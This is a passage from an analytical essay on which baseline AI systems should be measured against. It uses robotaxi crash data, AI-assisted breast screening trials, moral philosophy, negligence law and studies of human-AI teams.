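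A comparison of driving skill should adjust for empty cars, because having no one aboard reduces injuries without the software driving any better. A count of people hurt per mile shouldn't adjust, because those injuries are in fact avoided. But empty miles don't transport anyone, so it also helps to count only miles with a passenger. If four in ten robotaxi miles were empty, the 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would become 1.1 per million miles with a passenger, about 70% below the benchmark for all human driving.

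Robotaxis could also add traffic. At Waymo's crash rate, total injury crashes would rise only if its cars drove more than 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile they replaced.

### Who caused the crash

The Law Commissions' second standard, a driver who doesn't cause a fault accident, is harder to test with these figures. Waymo counts every crash its cars are in, whoever was to blame, and doesn't publish fault because it considers that a legal question. Insurance claims against a car's owner are a closer measure of fault, since they usually involve damage or injuries for which the owner may be liable. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo found that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the overall driving population. Compared with drivers of new cars, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and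 90%. The choice between these two baselines made little difference, though the study relied on Waymo's data.

The types of crash support the same conclusion. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where average drivers would have had 404. Front-to-rear crashes made up almost half of the remaining injury crashes and were only 48% below the benchmark. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

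A robotaxi that brakes abruptly could provoke rear-end crashes without being legally at fault. RoSPA gave the example of a car that stops sharply at an amber light when the driver behind expects it to continue. Jang looked for signs of this and found none, since driverless cars were standing still in 52% of their rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven vehicles. This is only an indirect check, because a car can brake too hard and still be moving when it is hit.

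Companies' descriptions of crashes are also an unreliable guide to who hit whom. Jang compared the language model's reading of these descriptions with the companies' separate records of where the vehicles made contact. The contact records showed the driverless car as the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified it as such in only seven of them. The model tended to follow the companies' account, even though it was instructed to consider only the contact. Jang therefore used the contact records to estimate how often driverless cars hit others from behind.

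### A driver who never looks away

Britain's standard for comparison is the careful and competent driver, but no one can calculate a crash rate for such drivers. Police may record that a driver in a crash was sober and attentive, but the rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Taxi drivers are another natural comparison for a robotaxi, but Waymo reports that public data on their crashes and mileage is also lacking.

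Waymo's researchers got around the problem with a reference model, a simulated driver they call NIEON, for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". The simulated driver is never drunk, drowsy or distracted, and always has its eyes on the danger. The test starts from a real crash:

1. Reconstruct the movements of the vehicles in the moments before the crash.
2. Replace the driver who had to react to the danger with Waymo's system, and see whether the crash still happens.
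3. Run the same situation again with the reference model in that driver's place.

When tested on 16 conflicts from fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, Waymo's system avoided 12 of the crashes and the reference model avoided ten.

The comparison is strict because it excludes the drunk and distracted drivers who worsen the average. But a difference of two cases out of 16 is weak evidence that the system is better. Suppose the two drivers had the same result in 14 cases and the system did better in the other two. If each were equally likely to do better in a case where their results differed, the system would do better in both a quarter of the time by chance. Taken alone, 12 out of 16 is consistent with a true success rate from about 48% to 93%.

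More cases from Chandler wouldn't solve every problem. Chandler is in the Phoenix area, where Waymo launched its public service, so the company already knew the streets. The sample also includes only crashes that a human driver failed to avoid. It would leave out a situation that people handle easily but that confuses the software, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand, unless someone had died there. The test therefore can't reveal mistakes that only the software makes, though it can show that the software avoids human ones.

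Waymo also reports that its system avoided 100% of simulated fatal crashes in Chandler when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. No whole number of cases out of 16 rounds to 82%, so that figure must cover a different set of simulations. The 100% result is less impressive than it sounds, because any system that obeyed the speed limit could avoid a crash that a driver caused by speeding.

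The reference model also leaves out much of what makes a driver careful, because it covers only how well a driver responds once a conflict has begun. Careful drivers avoid many conflicts, for instance by slowing down beside a row of parked cars in case a child runs out. The model therefore sets a lower standard than a careful and competent person for avoiding conflicts, but a higher one for attention, because careful people sometimes look straight at a motorcyclist and fail to notice the danger, or glance away at the wrong moment. The UK government accepts only that such a model may resemble a careful and competent driver under some definitions, and it warns that the findings come from a single company.

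### Companies that publish no mileage

All this evidence is about one company. US rules require operators of driverless cars to report their crashes but not how far the cars have driven, and IIHS found that only Waymo volunteered its driverless mileage. IIHS researchers counted 50 reportable crashes for Cruise and ten for Zoox, two other robotaxi companies, but we can't tell which company is safer without knowing the mileage. Ten crashes would be an excellent record over 20 million miles but worse than the average driver's over one million.

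Jang studied what kinds of crash driverless cars have, which doesn't require mileage, and so could include every company that files reports. But companies fill in these reports differently. Waymo records "none" as the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise recorded a remote operator. A researcher who counted only the "none" entries from 2021 to 2024 would find 456 crashes, 455 of them Waymo's.

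Across all the companies, turns across another vehicle's path and crashes with no other vehicle made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. The driverless cars also rear-ended another vehicle about once for every eight times they were rear-ended. With Waymo excluded, the ratio was about one to seven, but with so few crashes the true figure could be nearer one to two. These patterns suggest that the other companies' cars also avoid some typical human mistakes. They can't show whether those cars crash more or less often than people do, because a fleet could have a reassuring mix of crashes and still crash far too often.

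A crash rate for cars using Tesla's driver assistance would measure the driver and the software together, because a person has to watch the road and be ready to take over. It therefore wouldn't be comparable with the crash rate for Waymo's driverless cars. Salisbury (2026) reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe* that the company has renamed its Full Self-Driving system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, which describes it better. Drivers also choose when to switch the system on. If they use it mostly on easy roads, a comparison with all human driving will make it look safer than it is. A fair test would compare similar cars on the same roads with the system on and off. A claim about Tesla's cars without a human driver would need their driverless mileage as well as their crashes.

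## Should the bar be what people do now or the best they could do?

Parliament can require driverless cars to match careful and competent drivers, but it can't make every motorist drive that well. Employers have more control over how their own staff work. A hospital can hire a second radiologist to check each scan, and a benefits office can give its staff a checklist. Comparing a machine with the staff as they work now ignores these improvements, but comparing it with the improved process may lead an evaluator to reject the machine in favor of a process nobody ever sets up.

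### The case for current practice

The argument for judging machines against current human practice has four premises:

1. Harm that people cause now matters as much as harm a machine would cause.
2. A machine that takes over a decision replaces the people who make it now, not better ones.
3. The machine does less harm than those people.
4. Of two arrangements, the one that does less harm is better.

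In the agency example, the present staff make 5,000 harmful errors a year and the machine would make 3,500. If the staff would otherwise carry on as they are, the agency should use the machine.

The usability specialist Jakob Nielsen argues in *Compare AI to Average Humans, Not the Best Human* that a machine should pass if it beats the average of the people who usually do the task, when evaluators rate both on the same scale. He would use this test even for empathy, with patients rating how kindly they were treated from 1 to 7. In his view a machine needs to outperform only "the human you have available", and in remote parts of poor countries there may be nobody.

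The person available to decide a case can perform differently from the average. Suppose again that one exhausted colleague handles a tenth of the agency's cases and makes 2,120 of its 5,000 errors. If the machine took over only that colleague's cases, it would make 350 errors on them and the agency's total would fall to 3,230, compared with 3,500 if the machine took over every case. If rest let the exhausted colleague work as well as the others, the total would be 3,200 without the machine.

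The second premise also assumes that the staff will not improve. If their errors fell by 10% a year, they would make about 3,280 after four years, fewer than the machine makes now, though the machine might improve too.

Nielsen's own example shows how easy it is to stretch the third premise. He cites insurance data in which Waymo's cars had 0.08 injury claims per million miles and human drivers had 1.09, a 93% reduction. He then applies the 93% to all road deaths and estimates that self-driving cars could save almost 40,000 American lives a year, though he admits that the figure for injuries may not hold for deaths.

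The fourth premise ranks two arrangements, but an agency usually has more than two to choose from.

### The case for a higher bar

A bar set at current practice drops when an organization neglects its work. Suppose the agency stops training its staff and their errors rise from 5,000 to 7,000. A machine that makes 6,000 errors would have failed the year before but would now pass. This would make poor machines easiest to sell to the worst-run offices.

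The comparison also depends on cost. Suppose the machine costs £2 million a year, and the agency could spend the same sum on having a second person work through some of its cases, which prevents two harmful errors per 100 cases. If each second opinion costs £25, the agency can pay for 80,000 and prevent 1,600 errors, slightly more than the machine's 1,500. If each costs £50, it can pay for only 40,000 and prevent 800. The two options prevent the same number of errors when a second opinion costs about £27. Any savings on salaries count in the machine's favor, since the agency could spend them on second opinions.

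People can abuse the higher bar as well. A profession that wants to keep a machine out can always describe a better version of itself, with more staff, more time and perfect habits. The higher bar therefore counts only known, affordable methods, and it matters how much those methods have improved people's work when researchers measured it.

### What known methods achieve

The simplest method, which Olivier Sibony recommends, is to combine independent opinions. If the judges' errors are unrelated, averaging two judges' opinions reduces noise by about 29% compared with one, and averaging four halves it.

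Structured scoring breaks a judgment into parts. In a structured job interview, for example, every applicant answers the same questions and the interviewer scores each answer on a fixed scale. Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated in 2022 that scores from structured interviews correlate at 0.42 with later job performance, compared with 0.19 for unstructured ones. Kuncel and colleagues found a similar correlation, 0.44, for formulas, though the two estimates come from different studies with different adjustments. If the figures are roughly comparable, people using structured scoring can close most of the gap between an expert's overall impression and a formula.

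Checklists have a more mixed record. A 2009 study found that surgical deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and major complications from 11% to 7%, after staff at eight hospitals around the world began using a short World Health Organization safety checklist. Ontario later adopted surgical checklists across the province, and a 2014 study of 101 hospitals there found that deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change that could be chance. The Ontario hospitals started from a lower death rate, and some staff may have ticked the boxes without changing how they worked. The baseline for a machine should therefore be what a method achieves in ordinary use, which may be less than in its first trial.

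Staff can also follow a simple written rule, such as the bleeding score that was right more often than emergency doctors.

Breast screening offers some of the best measurements of the effect of a second opinion, because in many countries two radiologists read every mammogram. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 screenings in the Netherlands. Neither radiologist knew the other's decision, and the program called a woman back if either thought she needed more tests.

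| | First radiologist | Both radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 616 | 698 |
| Healthy women called back | 2,312 | 2,842 |

The second reader found 82 more cancers, a 13% increase, but also raised 530 more false alarms, between six and seven for each extra cancer. The extra cancers tended to be less aggressive, and some might never have made the woman ill. The first radiologists also knew that a colleague would read the same images, so they may have worked differently from radiologists who read alone.

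A second reader was cheap. A screening cost €66, and radiologists accounted for less than 10% of that. If the second reader accounted for half of the radiologists' share, the extra reading cost at most €3.30 per woman, or about €4,000 for each extra cancer found, excluding the cost of following up false alarms. Smaller studies have found less benefit. In *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, two readers found 148 cancers among 28,636 women, while single reading would have found 137, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

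The rule for settling disagreements affects the result as much as the second reader does. English screening centers send disagreements to arbitration instead of calling back every woman either reader flags. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (2026) covers 401,682 women in England. Among women at their first screening, the first reader wanted to call back 9.6%, and the final decision was to call back 7.5%. A second opinion with arbitration can therefore reduce false alarms, while the Dutch rule increased them.

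### Two radiologists in Sweden, one in America

European guidelines recommend two readers for each mammogram, but most US centers use one. The bar for AI software that helps radiologists is therefore higher in Europe than in the United States.

The Swedish MASAI trial tested software called Transpara against the European standard, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers at four sites randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard reading or reading with the software. In the second group, the software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas for radiologists to examine. One radiologist read the low-risk mammograms, and two read the high-risk ones.

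*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports the final results. The main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers that a screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
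| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers decided in advance that AI-supported screening would pass if it was followed by no more than 20% more interval cancers than screening by two radiologists. It was followed by 12% fewer, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 35% fewer to 18% more, so it only just passed. The trial therefore shows that AI-supported screening was not much worse on this outcome, but doesn't show whether it was better. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) nonetheless presents the 12% as a reduction caused by the AI.

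The evidence on cancers found at screening is stronger. Radiologists working with the software found 338, and pairs of radiologists without it found 262. But the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, 82 instead of 93. Unless chance put somewhat more cancers in the AI group, most of the 76 extra cancers were ones that doctors in the control group would have found at a later screening, or would never have found because they were harmless. If the extra cancers were found early, the AI group should have fewer cancers at the next screening.

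The software also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. This matters to the debate about baselines because a shortage of radiologists is the usual reason for not having two of them read each mammogram. But the trial compared two ways of organizing radiologists, and a radiologist read every mammogram in both groups, so it doesn't support using the software alone.

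A US trial is testing the same product against a lower bar. UCLA Health's *UCLA to lead $16 million national study on artificial intelligence* describes PRISM, the country's first large randomized trial of AI in breast screening. According to the trial listing on Power, PRISM compares a radiologist who uses the software with a radiologist working alone.

Suppose that one radiologist finds 6.2 cancers per 1,000 women and two find 7.0, as in the Dutch study, and that one radiologist with AI finds 6.6. If false alarms are equal, an American evaluator, who compares the software with one radiologist, will approve it, and a Dutch evaluator, who compares it with two, will reject it, although both have measured it correctly. In South Korea, which also uses single readers, radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with a different AI arrangement, compared with 5.01 without it. The Korean study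 shows that AI can help one radiologist find more cancers, but not whether a second radiologist would have helped more. A trial with a third group, in which two radiologists worked without AI, would answer both questions.

The countries also differ in how often they screen and what images they use. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, points out in *What MASAI reinforces about AI in USA screening mammography* that American screening is usually annual and uses 3D images. A woman screened every year, with one radiologist reading each mammogram, gets six readings in six years. In Britain, where women are screened every three years and two people read each mammogram, she gets four. The American system may therefore miss more cancers at each visit without missing more over a decade, so a fair account of the best human process has to include how often women are screened.

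Cost is the main American objection to a second reader. Solveig Hofvind and Christoph Lee, quoted in Radiology Business' *More proof that US radiologists must abandon the ‘single-reader paradigm’*, acknowledge that many people think it too expensive, but argue that extra readers would still spare women harm from false alarms. They discuss consensus meetings in Ireland, where radiologists reviewed the cases of 2,565 women on whom two readers had disagreed. The radiologists called back 40% for more tests and found 108 cancers.

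England is preparing an even larger trial of AI in breast cancer screening, a £10 million program that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). Recruitment has begun (The Cancer Letter, *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial*, 2026).

### The same software against one reader and two

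A Danish study compared the software with both human bars on the same mammograms. Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2023), in *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, ran Transpara 1.7.0 on 257,671 mammograms that radiologists had already read. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, says the Swedish researchers used the same version. The software scores each mammogram, so the Danish researchers chose a cutoff at which it would clear the same share of healthy women as the first radiologist did.

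| Who read the mammogram | Cancers caught | Healthy women cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 58.6% | 97.8% |
| First radiologist alone | 63.7% | 97.8% |
| Two radiologists, with a third for disagreements | 73.9% | 97.9% |
| Software in place of the first of the two | 74.6% | 97.9% |

The software alone did worse than a single radiologist, but when it replaced the first of two radiologists, the combined process did as well as the fully human one. The last row is partly simulated, because the researchers had to estimate what a third reader would have decided when the software and the remaining radiologist disagreed and no third reader had originally looked at the mammogram.

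The records also favor the radiologists, because of selective labels. Women got follow-up tests only if a radiologist called them back, so an early cancer that only the software flagged could be recorded as a false alarm. The software did flag 109 of the 562 interval cancers, while the first radiologist had flagged 39.

Other software has beaten the higher bar on past cases. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's system on mammograms from 115,973 British women and followed their records for 39 months. The software flagged 54.1% of the women who turned out to have cancer, more than the first reader (43.7%) or the two readers' final decision. It cleared 94.3% of healthy women, compared with the first reader's 95.2%. That is about 208 more cancers and 1,000 more false alarms than the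 first reader, or roughly five false alarms for each extra cancer, a slightly better ratio than the Dutch second reader's. But some of those cancers appeared years later, and an early callback might not have found them.

The system then ran silently alongside radiologists at two London screening services in 2023. At one of them it would have called back 11.3% of women, compared with 3.8% for the first reader. Its designers had to change the cutoff, which they had set on data from 2016. A system that beats the best human process on old records may need adjusting before it can do so in a clinic.

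### Professor Procrastinate

The choice between the two bars resembles the dispute between actualism and possibilism in moral philosophy. Holly Goldman (now Holly Smith) gave the first version of the standard example in 1978. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) describes a professor who has to decide whether to review a graduate student's paper before a job talk. She could write a better review than anyone else would, but if she agrees, she will put it off and never write it. An agency that might reform its work faces the same kind of choice.

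| Outcome | Professor Procrastinate | The agency |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Agrees and writes the review, and the student gets an excellent job | Turns down the machine and reforms, 3,000 errors |
| Second best | Declines, and the student gets mediocre comments and a lesser job | Buys the machine, 3,500 errors |
| Worst | Agrees but doesn't write it, and the student gets no job | Turns down the machine and doesn't reform, 5,000 errors |

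Possibilists think the professor should agree, because agreeing is part of the best thing she can do. Actualists think she should decline, because agreeing would actually lead to a worse outcome than declining. By the same reasoning, if an agency won't reform, an actualist would tell it to buy the machine, and a possibilist would tell it to reform instead.

Each view has an uncomfortable consequence. A possibilist has to tell the professor to agree even if the student's career will be ruined, because she could still write the review. An actualist lets her escape a duty just by being unreliable. By the same reasoning, an agency could excuse itself from training its staff because it never gets round to it.

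The philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter defended actualism in *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986), but they tried to keep what is right in both views by separating two questions. In a passage quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), they decide whether someone ought to do a particular thing by comparing it with what the person would do instead. They decide what the person ought to do at that time by comparing everything the person could do.

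An agency asking whether to buy an automated system should compare it with what would happen without it. If it is asking how to reduce its errors, it must also consider reforming how its staff make decisions. A vendor can answer the first question truthfully and leave a customer thinking it has answered the second.

Critics think that judging an action against what would happen otherwise can give absurd answers. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man can go to work, gamble at home or kill someone at home, and if he didn't gamble he would kill. By this standard he seems to have a duty to gamble, although he could simply go to work. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* replies that everyone agrees on the facts and on how the options rank, so they disagree only about what "ought" means. That seems right about the example, but the wording matters to a buyer,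 who usually hears only "you ought to buy this".

Jackson and Pargetter also had to explain how the professor can have both a duty to refuse the review and a duty to agree and write it. Their answer, quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), is that she has a duty to refuse only because she wouldn't write the review if she agreed to. Similarly, an agency that reforms loses its reason to buy a machine that is worse than the reformed process.

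The original debate is about one person's own later choices, so it fits institutions only loosely. A regulator or an adviser usually has to predict what other people will do, and in that situation the two sides largely agree. Possibilists think the professor's duty is to accept the review and write it, but they agree that a friend who knows she won't write it should advise her to decline. A regulator who can't make hospitals hire second radiologists should therefore plan on the radiologists they will have. That reasoning doesn't excuse the hospital's own managers, because they control the hiring.

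Timmerman and his co-author call their position hybridism and use two senses of "ought". One refers to the best a person can do, and the other, the "practical ought", takes the person's expected failings into account. In those terms, an agency that won't reform ought, in the practical sense, to buy the machine for now, but it is also failing in its duty to reform.

### When reform reaches only some cases

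Reforms are usually partial. Suppose the agency can find enough qualified people to assign two to only 40% of its cases. If errors are evenly spread across cases, it would make 0.4 × 3,000 + 0.6 × 5,000 = 4,200 errors, fewer than the present 5,000 but more than the machine's 3,500. It would have to assign two people to 75% of its cases to match the machine. Similarly, if the reform would cover every case but might never happen, it would need a 75% chance of happening for the expected number of errors to match the machine's.

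| Share of cases with two people | Harmful errors a year |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5,000 |
| 40% | 4,200 |
| 75% | 3,500 |
| 100% | 3,000 |

An agency that knows which cases are hard can do better. Suppose 80% of the staff's errors, or 4,000, fall in the hardest 40% of cases. Putting two people on those cases would remove two-fifths of those errors, leaving 2,400. Adding the 1,000 errors in the other cases gives a total of 3,400, slightly fewer than the machine makes. The software in the Swedish trial sorted cases this way, sending the riskiest mammograms to two radiologists.

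The agency could also put two people on 40% of its cases and use the machine for the rest. If errors are evenly spread, it would make 1,200 errors in the two-person cases and 2,100 in the machine's, or 3,300 in total. That is fewer than with either the machine alone or the partial reform, but an agency that compares the machine only with each human process would overlook this option.

To judge whether a reform will happen, an evaluator can look for a budget, a hiring plan and results from a pilot. Without them, there is little reason to expect the agency to cut errors to the 3,000 of the full two-person process. It may also make sense to give the approval an end date, so that the agency can buy the machine because it beats the present staff but must compare it with the staff again once any reform is in place.

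### Three legal tests

Courts have long had to decide how much better than ordinary practice people should be. In negligence cases, they compare the defendant with a reasonable person in the same circumstances. In *Position*, Rane (2024) proposes this standard as a goal for AI research and stresses that the reasonable person is not the average one. A reasonable driver wouldn't text at the wheel, even though an average driver may sometimes do so. The defendant's own limits don't lower the bar either. In *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case of 1837, a man ignored warnings that his haystack might catch fire, and it did, burning his neighbor's cottages. He argued that he had used his best judgment, but the court held him to the standard of a prudent person.

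A whole industry can fall below the standard too. In 1932 a US appeals court held a tug company liable in *The T. J. Hooper*, after its tugs lost two barges in a storm that radio broadcasts had forecast. Most tug owners didn't supply radios, but radios were cheap and reliable, and the court thought the industry had been too slow to adopt them. The court's standard comes close to requiring the best achievable process.

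The general test for negligence in the United States is what a reasonable person would do, but medicine has traditionally had a lower bar. Courts usually judged doctors by what other doctors customarily did, which is a version of current human practice. Under that rule, a clinic that follows the custom of using one radiologist per mammogram is probably not negligent, even if a second would have found the cancer. The medical rule is changing. In 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the law influence judges, approved a version that gives custom less weight. Each state decides whether to follow it.

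Product liability law uses the second test, comparing a product with a reasonable alternative design. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 summary, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk and not using it made the product unreasonably dangerous. The injured person usually has to show that a specific alternative was practical when the company sold the product, which guards against imaginary improvements.

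States differ on whether a claimant must prove that a safer alternative design existed. A Texas statute requires this in most design cases, while the highest courts of Pennsylvania (2014) and Connecticut (2016) declined to require it in every case. American judges are also still working out when software counts as a product. A European Union directive that applies to products sold after December 9, 2026 expressly covers software, but its test is the safety that people are entitled to expect, so a claimant doesn't have to describe a better design.

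The third test, the less discriminatory alternative, comes from US employment law. Suppose a company's hiring software accepts 50 of every 100 White applicants and 30 of every 100 Black applicants. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the company has to show that the software is job-related and necessary for the business. Even if it does, an applicant can win by identifying another method that would meet the company's needs with a smaller racial gap and that the company refuses to adopt. The company can't win by showing that its human recruiters used to accept only 25 of every 100 Black applicants. The law here sets the bar at the best workable alternative, which could be other software or a fairer interview.

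Congress wrote the test into the statute in 1991, but the federal government has largely stopped enforcing it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects instead of intent. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints of job discrimination, then moved to close its pending complaints of this kind. The order can't repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue. But without the commission's investigators, they have to find a better hiring method themselves and pay experts to show that it works.

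## What if people and machines decide together?

Most organizations that consider a machine can choose among four arrangements: people alone, the machine alone, people advised by the machine, and the machine with people handling the exceptions. An employer that wants fairer hiring, for example, could have recruiters read the software's scores before deciding, or let the software settle the clear applications and pass the rest to a recruiter. An evaluator who compares the machine only with people alone won't learn which of the four does the least harm.

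In the agency example, the staff make 5,000 harmful errors in 100,000 decisions, and the machine would make 3,500. Suppose every decision is a yes or a no, and both would be wrong in the same 1,000 cases. They would then disagree in 6,500 cases, with the machine right in 4,000 of them and the staff right in 2,500. If the staff saw the machine's answer before deciding, and settled a share s of the disagreements correctly, their number of errors would be

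1,000 + 6,500 × (1 − s)

| Arrangement | Harmful errors a year |
|---|---|
| People alone | 5,000 |
| People advised by the machine, who toss a coin when they disagree with it | 4,250 |
| Machine alone | 3,500 |
| Machine, with people handling its 10,000 most doubtful cases | 2,800 |
| People advised by the machine, who settle 80% of disagreements correctly | 2,300 |

The fourth row assumes that, in the doubtful cases, the staff would make 800 errors and the machine 1,500. Staff who settle disagreements by tossing a coin make 15% fewer errors than the staff do now. A vendor could truthfully advertise that improvement, but the agency would do better using the machine alone. Advised staff beat the machine alone only if they settle more than about 62% of disagreements correctly.

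Sometimes the law requires a person to make the final decision. Using the machine alone is then not an option, so it makes sense to compare staff who get its advice with staff who don't.

### What the experiments found

Experiments on people working with AI have mostly produced results like the coin toss. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It put the differences on a common scale, Hedges' g, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. If scores typically vary by 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a gap of five points.

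The combinations beat people alone by 0.64, but they did worse than the better of people or software alone by 0.23 (uncertainty range 0.07 to 0.39). The second comparison is slightly harsh on the combinations, because the better score in any experiment is partly luck, and an organization may not know in advance whether its staff or its software will do better.

When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 worse than the AI alone. One set of experiments shows this difference using the same design and an AI that was right 73% of the time in each task. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, and the AI's advice raised this to 69%, still below the AI alone. People alone identified birds in photographs 81% of the time, and 90% with advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at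 a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong.

The experiments mostly tested older kinds of AI, and in more than 95% of the combinations a person received the AI's advice and then made the final choice. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. By October 26, 2026, they had 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier collection. The combinations did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35.

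Only 171 of the 1,955 results (9%) came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The rest can show whether AI helped people, but not whether people helped the AI. The measures also mix speed, accuracy and creative quality, so they provide little direct evidence about safety. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process. They also included only peer-reviewed work, so many of the models tested are probably well behind current ones.

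Stronger models will probably make the second result worse for people. In the 2026 collection, AI alone was clearly better than people alone at choosing among fixed options, and about equal at creating things such as text. As AI overtakes people at more decisions, more tasks will resemble the hotel reviews and fewer will resemble the birds, unless people get better at spotting AI's mistakes.

Dividing the work may avoid some of this loss. In the 2026 collection, combinations in which people and AI handled different parts of a task did better, both against people alone and against the better of the two. The earlier review included only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance. The 2026 result is a correlation between studies that differ in many other ways, but it fits the Swedish trial of breast screening, in which software decided which mammograms needed a second radiologist.

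A machine can refer a case to a person only if it detects that the case is unusual. It won't refer a case like Meehl's broken leg, because the fact that makes the case unusual is missing from its data. Someone therefore has to be able to take a case back from the machine, and the agency has to decide whom to trust with that power.

### Who should overrule the machine?

Only about one in ten of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied did better than the algorithm when they overruled it. A court couldn't have identified those judges by how often they overruled it, because the other judges did so at similar rates and for similar defendants. The two groups also had similar backgrounds, political affiliations and years of experience, except that the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

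The researchers found the difference by building a model that predicted the judges' decisions from the recorded facts. Goldberg's models of clinical judges had usually been more accurate than the judges they copied, and this model also outperformed the less accurate judges. The better judges outperformed the model of themselves, so they must have been using useful information missing from the records. The less accurate judges gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address, and in a survey they attached far more importance to demographic factors such as race. They also required money bail more often, while the better judges more often ordered drug treatment or counseling.

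These results support letting some people overrule a machine and not others. Meehl's test, which counts how often an expert is right about the exceptions, would have to be applied to each judge separately, and a new judge has no record to check. Limiting the number of overrides would restrain good judges as much as bad ones, though it might still help where few people have useful extra knowledge. Angelova and colleagues cite research in which managers who often overruled hiring recommendations ended up with worse employees.

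The result also depends on the machine. In the Dane County bail trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no sign that the risk score alone would do better than the judge, so a court there would have had no good reason to remove the judge's discretion.

Advice can also change judges' decisions without giving them new information. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges received an explicit recommendation with cases in which they did not. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that a judge who followed the official advice can share the blame if a released defendant commits a crime. An evaluator therefore can't work out how well a judge and an algorithm will do together just from how accurate each is alone. *Man and machine* concludes from the wider research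 that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's output too readily. Mori, Kopylov and colleagues warn doctors about it in *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, a position statement for Europe's society of gastrointestinal endoscopy. A doctor who assumes the software will find every abnormality may look less carefully. The opposite habit, algorithm aversion, is distrusting a machine after seeing it make a mistake.

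Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described algorithm aversion in 2015. They let some participants watch an algorithm make forecasts, then asked all participants to choose between the algorithm and a human forecaster. Those who had watched the algorithm were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the person.

A user who gives up on a machine after one mistake is applying the perfection standard. If the agency's machine is wrong in 3.5% of cases, a staff member who checks 100 of its decisions has a 97% chance of seeing at least one error. Almost every useful machine would fail that test, and so would almost every colleague, but people rarely see a colleague's errors laid out in the same way.

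Staff would do no better than the machine alone if they always followed it, making their pay a waste, and no better than they do now if they always ignored it. In practice, they sometimes follow it and sometimes ignore it. Mori and colleagues note that endoscopists don't always accept correct suggestions or reject wrong ones, and that there is no established way to remove these biases. They propose measures including fewer false alarms, realistic expectations and practice with the particular system.

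### A baseline that fell in three months

Using a machine may also change how well people work without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that began using software to spot polyps at the end of 2021. The clinics were taking part in a trial that switched the software on or off depending on the date. For colonoscopies done without the software, the researchers compared how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. They left out each clinic's first 100 colonoscopies with the software. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

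| Period | Software | Colonoscopies | Share that found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it arrived | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived | On | 734 | 25.3% |

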